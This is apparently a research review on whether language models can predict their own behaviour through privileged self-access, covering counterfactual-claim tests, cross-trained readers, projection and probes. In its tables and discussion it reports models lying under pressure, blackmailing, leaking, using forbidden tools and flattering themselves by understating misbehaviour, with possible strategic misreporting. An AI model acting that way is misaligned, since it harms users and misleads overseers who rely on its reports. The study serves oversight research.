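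The hints on the exam questions pointed to a random option, which was sometimes the correct one, so the target's answer was more likely to be correct when a hint made no difference. A reader that knows the correct answers can exploit this, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it probably raised Opus's score.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, found a similar weakness when models had to name, at the end of an answer, any supplied information the answer depended on. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential information. Guessing scores 0.50. Training Qwen3-8B on its own counterfactual answers raised its score from 0.49 to 0.86. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 when the supplied information was a user's suggestion.

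That improvement should be interpreted cautiously, because simply attributing the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores 0.76 to 0.89 without using a model. Zhou and colleagues therefore also looked only at answers that matched the suggestion, where this rule gives the same verdict every time. The trained models could still distinguish answers caused by the suggestion from those that were not. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect, and they did not train an outside model for comparison.

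### Training brings the target level with a stronger outsider

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about itself and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. Both models improved on the hint tests, as the table shows, even though none of the claims were about planted hints. Qwen3-8B overtook Opus on opinions, with about 87 per cent correct, but remained well behind it on exam questions, with 65 per cent.

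They then tested the models on claims from investigations kept out of the training data. Some came from WildChat and others from transcripts in which an automated auditor had steered the target into awkward situations. They report AUROC, the probability that a reader rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1.

Both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus on every set. On the WildChat claims, Qwen3-8B differed from Opus by −0.001 (95% interval −0.021 to 0.020) and Qwen3.5-397B by 0.013 (−0.009 to 0.035). A target trained on tens of thousands of examples of its own behaviour did about as well as a stronger model that had only read the transcript. Opus models also chose the behaviours and designed the edits, which might have given Opus an advantage. Any such advantage is probably small, because on claims about Gemma, Opus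 scored 0.814, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.819 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.793.

Access to the target's internals did not help Opus either. Karvonen and colleagues let it use three tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled features. On the claims about Gemma, its AUROC with each tool was between 0.808 and 0.812, slightly below its score without them. One tool's output described both the edited feature and the behaviour fairly often, but it described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

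Samuel Marks, a co-author of the study, gave a reason for this in the discussion under the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He said that because the researchers identify causes by editing the prompt, every cause they find is a visible feature of the prompt, which suits a reader who works from the text. He expects such tools to be more useful where nobody can make a clean edit, for example when a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

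### No advantage in either direction

Matching Opus doesn't show whether the target used private information, because Opus is more capable and might have made up for not having that information. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison of a self-trained model with a cross-trained one.

| Target | Self-trained reader | Cross-trained reader | Training claims for each reader | Test claims | Did the target do better? |
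|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 23,944 | 1,497 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 23,944 | 1,392 | No |

All four readers came close to Opus or matched it, and the differences between self-trained and cross-trained readers were within the margin of error. The paper shows the scores only in a chart, but the interval for Qwen3-8B's difference from Opus on the same 1,497 claims gives a rough idea of the test's precision. If the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained readers is about as precise, it could have missed an advantage of 0.01 or 0.02 AUROC but is unlikely to have missed one of 0.05.

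Training changes a target's behaviour, but the labels still describe the target as it was before, and this drift might hide a real advantage. Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty on drift, which kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and its predictions did not improve. They didn't repeat the comparison with Llama under the penalty, but drift doesn't obviously explain the lack of an advantage.

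A gap may also have been more likely among the claims they removed before testing. These claims described a vague mechanism, for example that a story's elements together make a certain character name more likely. On them, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Opus 0.822, while the two were level on the claims they kept. A cross-trained Llama might have gained as much from the same training, but nobody has reported its score on the vaguer claims, though the data are public.

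### Why hint removal gave the opposite result

Li and colleagues had used the same two models and found that the self-trained Qwen beat the cross-trained Llama by 25 points at predicting the effect of removing a hint. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure what explains the conflict and offer two possibilities.

The first is that the effect is fragile. Binder and colleagues had also found no advantage on a similar task with other models. But a 25-point gap is far too large to be sampling noise, and Guo and colleagues found that self-predictions on hint removal followed current behaviour in five open models. Calling the effect fragile also doesn't identify what makes it disappear, which might be the choice of models, the training settings or the question.

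The second possibility is a shortage of data. On this account, a model has to learn how the target generally behaves before it can learn to use any private signal, and it learns this faster on a narrow task. The 23,944 claims cover thousands of different behaviours and may not be enough, whereas Li and colleagues needed only about half as many examples, all with one kind of edit. This is plausible, but the published results don't show whether either reader was still improving when training ended.

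The tasks also differ in how much projection can add, which may matter at least as much. In hint removal, projection gave Qwen an answer that Llama could only guess. In CHIVE, the reader already has most of what projection could supply, because it sees the target's reply and the rate of the behaviour. The target still has to judge, in a single word, how an edit would affect a reply of up to 500 tokens. Most of Binder and colleagues' models also failed to predict properties of long replies.

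### Later evidence

No published work appears to have rerun the Qwen and Llama comparison on CHIVE claims. The closest is *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026), which gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the observer, that answers questions about what the model does in its ordinary role as assistant. The observer detected lies, flattery and cheating in transcripts with an average AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647. The paper attributes the difference to privileged access.

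This is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers tested only one direction, and GLM-5.3, an outside model with no training on Qwen's record, scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts. Training evidently left the other two outside models worse at the task than GLM-5.3. On the flattery test, those two scored only 0.59 to 0.63 across all training settings. As the paper describes that test, the user always states the opposite of the assistant's usual verdict, so a reader could do well by checking whether the assistant had agreed. Because the two models missed a cue that was visible in the transcripts, their scores can't show how much prediction depends on private information.

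The observer trained on CHIVE claims only in the second stage, when it learned to reason before answering. After that stage it averaged 0.823 when it reasoned, practically the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822. The 0.907 result is for answers without reasoning, and the observer reached about that level in the first stage, with no CHIVE data.

A smaller test in the paper's appendix is more informative about the conflict. The reader sees only a user's message and answers multiple-choice questions about the reply Qwen would give. Some questions ask which example or value the reply will name.

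| Reader | All questions correct (%) | Specific example or value correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle (reads Qwen's activations) | 71 | 71 |
| Observer | 63 | 60 |
| Untrained Qwen, asked in the conversation | 58 | 62 |
| Untrained Qwen, shown the message as pasted text | 50 | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48 | 35 |
| Cross-trained outsider | 43 | 31 |

Untrained Qwen predicted its own example correctly far more often than GLM-5.3 did, but most of this lead disappeared when it was shown the same message as text about another conversation. We would expect this from projection, which is easiest when the model is already in a position to reply. There were only about 98 questions, but a 27-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. Access to activations also helped here, where the reply was still unknown, although a similar tool had not helped Opus on CHIVE claims.

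### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers could test the data-shortage account with a learning curve, by training Qwen and Llama on increasing numbers of claims about each target, from perhaps 1,500 to 100,000, and scoring all four combinations of reader and target at each step. If the account is right, the two readers of a target should improve together until the outsider levels off and the target keeps improving. If they level off together, more data won't separate them. Generating 100,000 claims about one target would cost roughly $53,000 in Opus calls at the rate Karvonen and colleagues report for training data, but they found that a cheaper investigator could do the work for less than a tenth of the price.

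To test whether the advantage is fragile, researchers would repeat the hint-removal task in both directions, with several model pairs and several training runs for each. An advantage that appeared in some runs but not others would support the first explanation, while a consistent advantage would mean that something about the CHIVE task removes it.

The same experiment could also test the third explanation if half the readers saw the target's original answer and only had to say whether it would change. If a large advantage shrank in this half, that would suggest the information the reader starts with matters. Researchers could then select CHIVE claims about behaviour that shows in the first word of a reply, where a single forward pass might be enough.

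## How much of a self-prediction is true of every model

Karvonen and colleagues found that a target and an outside model, trained on the same record, predicted the target about equally well. That could happen if both relied mainly on what language models share. Two studies from 2026 measure this shared part directly. Blandfort and Pawar asked models about AI agents in general as well as about themselves. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, focused on questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong.

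### The same question about "you" and about AI agents in general

In most of the experiments so far, the reader predicted a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar instead asked for a rate, which is how often the target does something in a certain kind of situation. In their sycophancy evaluation, the target answers an exam question and a user then insists that another option is correct. The rate is the share of correct first answers that the target abandons. They measured it separately for each of 57 exam subjects, with 20 questions per subject. A reader that predicts the target well should be able to identify the subjects in which it abandons correct answers most often.

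They compared four ways of predicting these rates.

1. Ask the target in how many cases out of 100 "you" would change your answer.
2. Ask the target the same thing about "capable AI agents in general".
3. Ask the other models about themselves and average their answers.
4. Ask no model anything, and average the other models' measured rates.

If the target knows something particular to itself, its answers to questions about "you" should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general or the other models' answers about themselves. The other models' measured rates indicate how much of the target's behaviour is common to all the models, and a target could have self-knowledge without predicting its own behaviour better than those rates do.

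Blandfort and Pawar score each set of predictions by its correlation with the measured rates. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the rates and 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores the overall level, so a reader who puts every rate 20 points too low can still score 1. A reader who gives the same prediction for every subject scores 0.

Llama 3.3 70B, one of the targets, predicted that it would give way 0 per cent of the time in every subject, so its predictions could not rank the subjects. When it saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. The average of the other models' measured rates correlated with Llama's behaviour at +0.37.

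The full study covers nine evaluations and twelve entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, once with written reasoning switched off and once at low effort. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts on one part of the data and wrote down their claims, then scored the predictions once on a held-out part.

When the models saw only a description of the situation, answers about "you" correlated with behaviour at +0.04 on average, and answers about AI agents in general at +0.16. The table shows the correlations when the models saw the exact test questions.

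| Behaviour | Asked about "you" | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves | Other models' measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring some applicants by age, race or sex | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 | +0.83 |
| Giving up a correct answer (sycophancy) | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
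| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 | +0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| Average | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.53 |

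Asking about AI agents in general instead of "you" did not make the predictions worse. The difference between the two questions was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.03), slightly in favour of the general one. That lead comes from the forbidden-tool evaluation, where the models mostly denied that they would ever use the tool. The simple average over the other eight evaluations is +0.26 for both questions.

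The other models' average answers did better still, at +0.35, but this overstates how well any one of those models predicts the target. Averaging removes most of the models' individual errors, and the target's own answers had no such correction. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time and checks which model's behaviour they fit.

### Whose behaviour the answers fit

Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers about itself against the behaviour of every model in the study. The answers correlated with the answering model's own behaviour at +0.27 and with the other models' behaviour at +0.25, a very small advantage. The +0.27 is higher than the +0.24 in the table because this test skips sets of identical answers. The advantage was similar when the question was about AI agents in general.

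This test is needed because equal scores for the two questions don't prove that the answers are generic. A model that finds an exam question hard may predict a low score for any model it is asked about. Something like this happened when the researchers gave six models the test questions and asked each of them how a named model would do. The models' answers about other models fitted their own exam results (+0.28) better than those of the model they had been asked about (+0.21). Answers to the general question may therefore contain some information about the target through this kind of projection. But if much of the accuracy came from projection, the answers would fit the target clearly better than they fit other models.

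The wording of the questions could also have hidden a difference, since even the general version addressed the model as "you" when describing the situation. A model might have imagined itself in that situation and reported the result as a fact about AI agents. The researchers therefore rewrote the description in the third person, so that the two versions differed only in the subject of the final question. With the test questions in view, the model scored +0.37 when asked about itself and +0.38 when asked about a typical AI agent.

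In another test, each of six models saw part of a model's measured record in the prompt and predicted the rates that had been left out. Each model did this for all six, including itself. The predictions averaged +0.24 when the record was the predicting model's own and +0.25 when it was another model's, so models evidently made no better use of their own record than of another's. The test resembles Binder and colleagues' comparison of self-trained and cross-trained models, except that the record is in the prompt and the weights stay the same.

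Two studies of self-description support the same conclusion. In *The Quine Test* (2026), one model described itself in up to 2,000 words, and a second model read the description before making 110 choices between two options. The description brought the second model's choices no closer to the first model's than a generic prompt did. Any gain was probably below 0.01, compared with 0.097 when the text listed the first model's answers to the same items. A fresh copy of the first model chose more like the original than other models did, with or without the description.

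*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how models describe their own personalities with how people rate them. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5, from three companies, described themselves very similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. Other models gave more distinctive descriptions, but these did not always match how people rated them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as the least guarded of nine models, while human raters put it slightly above average for guardedness. Across those nine models, self-descriptions and human ratings correlated only for wordiness.

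### How much there was to know

A failure to find self-knowledge means little if the models hardly differ. Suppose every model struggles with the same exam subjects. A target with perfect self-knowledge would then predict the same ranking as a reader who knew only how models do in general, and no test on those subjects could separate the two. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a target's behaviour is its own with the following formula:

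model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the target's rates and the average rates of the other models. The ceiling c is the highest correlation any predictor could reach, given the noise in the measured rates. If r were 0.8 and c were 0.9, the share would be 1 − 0.79, or 0.21, so about a fifth of the measurable variation would be specific to the target. This share is an upper limit on the target's self-knowledge, because the target may be unable to report some of that variation.

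The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.10 for choosing the wrong answer that earns more points, so the equal scores on these two evaluations are weak evidence against self-knowledge. The share was 0.76 for favouring some applicants over others, 0.69 for handing customers to a human and about 0.97 for breaking airline policy.

The airline results are less one-sided than the overall average. On both airline evaluations, which are among those with the most model-specific behaviour, answers about "you" scored 0.20 higher than answers about AI agents in general. But each evaluation has only seven test conditions and both use the same recorded conversations, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. Other models' answers about themselves did as well or better. The models saw only how each conversation began, so a long exchange would be hard for anyone to predict.

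The applicant evaluation is a better test because the models saw everything that defined each decision and there was much model-specific behaviour to predict. The two questions tied at +0.26 in that evaluation.

A small signal remains after removing the part shared with other models. Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of +0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) between the target's answers when it could see the test questions and the part of its behaviour that the other models' average did not explain. Most of this correlation came from the applicant and sycophancy evaluations. Direct self-reports based on a description alone added nothing detectable.

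This remainder could be self-knowledge, but it could also come from a generally good reading of the test questions that the other models' average misses. To tell which, the researchers measured how the target's answer changed when the question was about "you" instead of AI agents in general. If the word "you" made the target use self-knowledge, its answer should go up where its rate was higher than the other models' and down where it was lower. When the target could see the test questions, the correlation between these changes and how far its rate was from the other models' average was −0.03 with one wording and +0.05 with the other, neither reliably different from zero.

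### Flattering answers

The word "you" did affect the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they could see the test questions. For exam accuracy, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main claims.

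Self-reports were lower than measured behaviour by 19 points on average, and by 42 on the forbidden-tool evaluation. Asking about AI agents in general removed much of this understatement, but the predictions were no more accurate. When models had only a description, the average error was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the question about "you". In the evaluation where a wrong answer earns more points, models were nearly right on average about themselves but overestimated AI agents in general by 31 points.

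A more detailed description of a behaviour can make a model more likely to deny it. When the description was vague, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose the overvalued answer 75 per cent of the time. When the description called the behaviour "picking a wrong answer for points", its prediction fell to zero.

The models might have known how they would behave but not admitted it, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to make admission easier. They asked models only how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, so that no model had to admit to a particular one, but this recovered no useful signal. Another prompt used slang and assured the model that models do this all the time. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's correlation on the forbidden-tool evaluation to about +0.47 but did not work for other models. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic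 misreporting.

### Frontier models and training

The larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models' (−0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible. When the models could see the test questions, the averages were +0.36 for the larger models and +0.32 for the smaller ones. The larger models' answers also predicted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Where the larger models did improve, they seem to have become better at predicting AI assistants in general.

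The three frontier models are a small sample, and on some agentic evaluations they never misbehaved, which left nothing to rank. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to give somewhat better self-reports (r = 0.48), but the association was not statistically significant. A larger group of models might confirm it.

Training a model on a record of its own behaviour helps it predict itself, but also changes the model. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how readily they agree with statements about themselves, measured as how much more often they affirm a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". They chose this measure because models differ in it. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with its behaviour on kinds of statements left out of the training.

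| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. The figures show this more clearly for Qwen, which predicted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama predicted its new behaviour better, as did the models that Guo and colleagues trained with a penalty on drift.

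Training can also make a model's self-knowledge appear to improve when the model has only become more like other models. After training, Gemma's self-report score on the applicant evaluation rose from 0 to +0.41. The average of other models, which uses no information from Gemma, also predicted the trained Gemma better than the original, by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29. After the same subtraction, the other three models gained between 0.07 and 0.14. Training brought no consistent improvement on the other evaluations.

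### Rates and single answers

A model could predict its next answer well and still estimate poorly how often it behaves in a certain way. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on Binder and colleagues' task, in which the model predicts a property of its reply to one prompt. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the task rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Qwen3 30B's accuracy rose from 34.2 to 70.2 per cent, while its correlation rose only from +0.13 to +0.20.

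Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its next reply within a forward pass, so training can teach it to report a property of that reply. No single pass contains the rate at which the model would give way across hundreds of conversations, so it would need to have learned that rate as a fact or to work it out from many imagined cases. This is a hypothesis, and they did not examine the models' internals to test it.

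The hypothesis explains poor self-reports based on a description better than it explains the results when the model could see the test questions. In that condition, the model predicted its behaviour on each of 20 questions separately, and the researchers averaged the predictions. It had to imagine only one case at a time, yet its predictions still fitted other models almost as well as they fitted itself. Training on single prompts barely helped here either, raising Llama's correlation from +0.45 to +0.50 and Qwen's from +0.23 to +0.24.

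For sycophancy, this agrees with Binder and colleagues' own finding that a self-trained Llama predicted its reaction to "Are you sure?" no better than GPT-4o did. Blandfort and Pawar propose having the model write out its reply before predicting, to test whether models can simulate themselves on these questions but don't do so unless prompted.

### Questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong

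Ashuach and colleagues asked whether a model's hidden states (its activations as it reads a question) contain information, missing from another model's hidden states, about whether the first model will answer correctly. The predictions came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, not from a model's written output.

The procedure for one target, such as Llama 3.1 8B, is as follows.

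1. Llama answers thousands of questions, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record Llama's hidden states at the last token of each question, before it has produced any of its answer.
3. They train a probe to predict from these states whether Llama's answer will be right.
4. They train other probes to predict the same thing, Llama's success or failure, from the hidden states of other models reading the same questions.

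The other targets were Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each of the three targets also served as an outside source for the other two. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers but does not answer questions, was another outside source. Three datasets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

On the full factual datasets, Gemma was the only model whose own states predicted its success better than the best outside source did. Gemma's states also tended to predict the other models' success well, so its advantage may come from better information about which questions are difficult in general. In mathematics, no model's own states had an advantage.

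This result could arise even if each model had private information, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On average, two of the models were both right or both wrong on 72 to 83 per cent of the questions, depending on the dataset. Suppose two models match in this way on 80 questions out of 100, and a probe on the first model's states predicts perfectly whether that model will succeed. The same predictions would be correct for the second model on 80 questions, without any information specific to the second model.

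The researchers therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions that either the target or the outside model answered correctly, but not both. The table shows the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best outside probe. As in the CHIVE tests, guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Target | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, models disagree | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, models disagree | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, models disagree |
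|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 | +0.032 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |

Where the models disagreed, the target's own states had a statistically significant advantage in all nine factual comparisons. A more flexible probe gave the same pattern. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5 per cent of the remaining room for improvement, calculated like the NSG. In AUROC, it was between 0.015 and 0.034.

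The probes were also poor at this task. The targets' own probes scored between about 0.50 and 0.57 on these questions, and the best outside probes between about 0.48 and 0.56. These scores are calculated from the published percentages and averaged over all the layers examined. Their own probes' advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects each model retrieving, or failing to retrieve, a particular fact.

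Scoring only the disagreements also puts the outside model at a disadvantage. If Qwen's states indicate that Qwen is about to fail, its probe will tend to predict that Llama will fail too. On the selected questions, Qwen fails only when Llama succeeds, so this information is always misleading. Part of the gap may therefore come from misleading information in the outside model's states rather than useful information in the target's.

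Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that the questions models disagree on are simply harder. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe to a similar degree, whereas the outside probes' performance fell further. But selecting disagreements would itself cause that larger drop. The embedding model is a better answer to the problem, because it has no successes or failures of its own to mislead a probe, and probes on the target's states did better than probes on any outside source, including the embedding model. The gap is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, though its size doesn't show how much of that the target's own states supply.

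Adding a larger outside model, Qwen3 32B, as a source reduced the advantage in some cases but did not remove it. The three smaller targets kept a significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only Llama kept one on Mintaka.

In mathematics, the target's states had no advantage even where the models disagreed. On MATH, with more than 2,500 disagreements for each pair of models, the differences were between −0.004 and −0.011. GSM1K had only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair, so its results are much less certain. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that mathematical difficulty depends on the problem's structure, which any model can read. Timing might also matter, because the probe reads the states at the end of the question, before the model has made the mistakes that will decide the outcome. A mathematical answer could include up to 2,048 tokens of working, whereas a factual answer had at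 most 32.

Predicting whether an answer will be right is also different from predicting what the answer will be. A probe can predict that a model will get a trivia question wrong without indicating which wrong answer the model will give. If the question is yes/no, a reader who knows the correct answer can infer the model's answer from this prediction, but not if the question is open-ended.

Selecting disagreements would also make a test of counterfactual answers unfair. Like Hase and Potts's selection of questions, it would rule out projection for the outsider but not for the target.

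## What a self-prediction advantage would show

A self-prediction advantage is a difference between two accuracy scores, whereas privileged access is a claim about how the target earned its score. To get from one to the other, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The target predicts its own answers more accurately than an outsider does.
2. Both readers had the same public evidence about the target.
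3. Both could use that evidence equally well.
4. Neither a shared prior nor projection explains the gap.

If all four are true, the target must have used something the outsider could not access. But a large gap can appear even when one of the last three is false, so an experiment has to rule out the other explanations.

| Premise | Rival account | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The target does better | The gap is chance, or comes from averaging over unlike tasks and targets | Compare readers on the same target and the same questions, with enough of them |
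| Same public evidence | The target saw more, such as its own hidden reasoning | Show both readers the same text, and add a simple reader that sees only the input |
| Equal skill | The outsider is worse at this kind of task | Exchange the roles, and add a stronger outsider |
| No shared prior or projection | The outsider guesses less well how models answer, or each reader just gives its own answer | Ask about other models, use a near-copy of the target as the outsider, and score disputed questions separately |

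### Checking the premises

Even the first premise can be hard to establish. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models with no special training four tasks, such as predicting a particular word of their own reply. They concluded that models generally predict themselves better than other models predict them (p = 0.021). Self-prediction averages 64.2 per cent in the paper's results table. If the table's other ten rows show how well each model predicts the whole group, those models average 63.4 per cent, and five of them score higher than 64.2. On that reading, self-prediction is about six points better for choices in ethical dilemmas, but about four points worse when the model has to identify which of five similar questions led to a given reply.

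Public evidence is also easy to overlook. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a study in which a model learned from examples to predict labels that the experimenters had calculated from its own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text, before the model's first layer had processed it, did as well as the model or better, so the model's success didn't show that it had access to those activations. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label. Any self-prediction test would benefit from including a simple classifier of this kind, because if it matches the target, the target's success doesn't require private information.

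Exchanging the roles, as Binder and colleagues did with Llama and GPT-4o, deals with an outsider that is bad at the task in general, but not with one that has the wrong expectations about a particular target. An experimenter can address that second problem by giving the target preferences that nobody would expect. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose condos, refrigerators and other things on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five features, and the training examples included the choices but not the weights.

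When Plunkett and colleagues asked the trained models how much each feature counted, the answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind the models' choices. For models without this training, which had only general information about what buyers want, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. This is good evidence that a shared prior doesn't explain the trained models' accuracy. However, an outsider who watched the trained models make enough choices could calculate the weights, which is how the researchers measured them. The models may also have stored facts about their preferences during training instead of observing how those preferences affect their choices.

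Another control asks the same model about a different subject, as Blandfort and Pawar did when they asked about AI agents in general. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) applies this control to experiments that add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model detects it. The researchers altered a model's activations but asked it about a fictional model whose conversation it had just read. At many layers, the model reported tampering in the fictional model about as often as in itself. It had no evidence of tampering in the fictional model, so its reports about itself may not come from inspecting its own state either.

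### A worked example of projection

Suppose two models give the same answer to 80 of 100 yes/no counterfactual questions. An experimenter shows both of them the first model's explanations and asks what the first model would answer. Both ignore the explanations and give their own answers. The first model scores 100, assuming it answers consistently, and the other scores 80.

| Questions | Number | Target correct | Outsider correct |
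|---|---|---|---|
| The models agree | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The models disagree | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The whole gap comes from the 20 disputed questions. The outsider gets all of them wrong, though random guessing would get about ten right. A score far below chance on disputed yes/no questions is therefore a sign of projection. Researchers could look for it in any dataset that includes the outsider's own answers.

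Projection is still a sensible policy for the outsider. Its own answer is the right prediction four times out of five, so it should predict a different answer only on questions where it has reason to think the two models are more likely to disagree than agree.

Now suppose the outsider starts using the explanations. They help it correct eight of the disputed answers but mislead it on two it had right, so its score rises from 80 to 86. The target continues to project and still scores 100. The explanations raised the outsider's score by six points and the target's by none, so the target's lead did not come from reading its explanations. Comparing only the final scores would make the target seem to understand its explanations better. The outsider's NSG is 6/20, or 0.30, and the target's is undefined because it had no errors to remove.

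A target that scores 100 without an explanation can't improve with one, so its zero gain doesn't show that it failed to understand the text. Comparing gains keeps us from attributing the results of projection to the explanation, but it can't show whether the target has privileged access, because any access the target already had would be reflected in its score without the explanation.

The size of the gap also depends on which outsider the experimenter chooses. A model that agrees with the target on 95 of the 100 questions would score 95 by assuming the target would answer as it does, which would reduce the gap from 20 points to 5 without any change in the target. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed their test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* around this point. They compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random values training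 started from, and did not train any of them to predict themselves.

For pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

To get the prompted measure, Song and colleagues asked each model which sentence is better English, or whether a sentence is acceptable. They then correlated the prompted preferences of each model A with the direct preferences of each model B, including when A and B are the same model. We expect the correlation to be higher when the two models are more similar. Privileged access should raise it above what similarity predicts when A and B are the same model.

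They found no such advantage. They compared how well a model's prompted answers matched its own probabilities and those of other models, using 294 sentence pairs on which the models differed. The difference was not statistically significant when the other model was a version with a different random seed or belonged to the same family. It was significant only for unrelated models. A model's answers about grammar are therefore informative about similar models, but not especially about itself.

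Naphade and colleagues instead compared the target's predictions with the results of its own projection. They asked GPT-5.2 to choose between two actions in an ethical dilemma, either after written reasoning or immediately. In a third condition, they asked it to predict immediately what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions matched the reasoned choices more closely than the immediate choices did, so the model hadn't simply reported its first reaction.

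But they measured closeness with the KL divergence, which heavily penalises misplaced confidence. If the model chooses one of two actions 70 per cent of the time after reasoning, an immediate choice that gives that action 99 per cent has a divergence of 0.78, while a prediction of 50 per cent, which requires no knowledge of the model, has a divergence of only 0.08. GPT-5.2's predictions could therefore have been closer than its immediate choices just because it was less certain when asked to predict.

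### Whether projection is privileged access

When the target projects, it reaches the right answer in a way that the outsider can't. On a thin view of privileged access, a method only has to be reliable and unavailable to others, so projection qualifies, at least when the outsider can't run the target's weights.

Singh and colleagues accept this but don't think it amounts to introspection. When a model works out that it would say "Togo" and reports the second letter, it is using an ordinary computation about countries. A model that classifies the mood of a film review also uses its hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. They require a second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own processing, such as that it produced an answer by guessing. An accurate report doesn't show that a second-order computation took place, because an ordinary one can produce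 the same report.

Comsa and Shanahan propose a more lenient, "lightweight" definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). It requires an accurate report of an internal state and a causal process that links the state to the report, but gives little weight to privileged access.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song et al., objects with an example. An experimenter takes a feverish person's temperature while they sleep and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person then says they have a fever, their report is accurate and their body temperature caused it, but they learned about the fever the way anyone else could.

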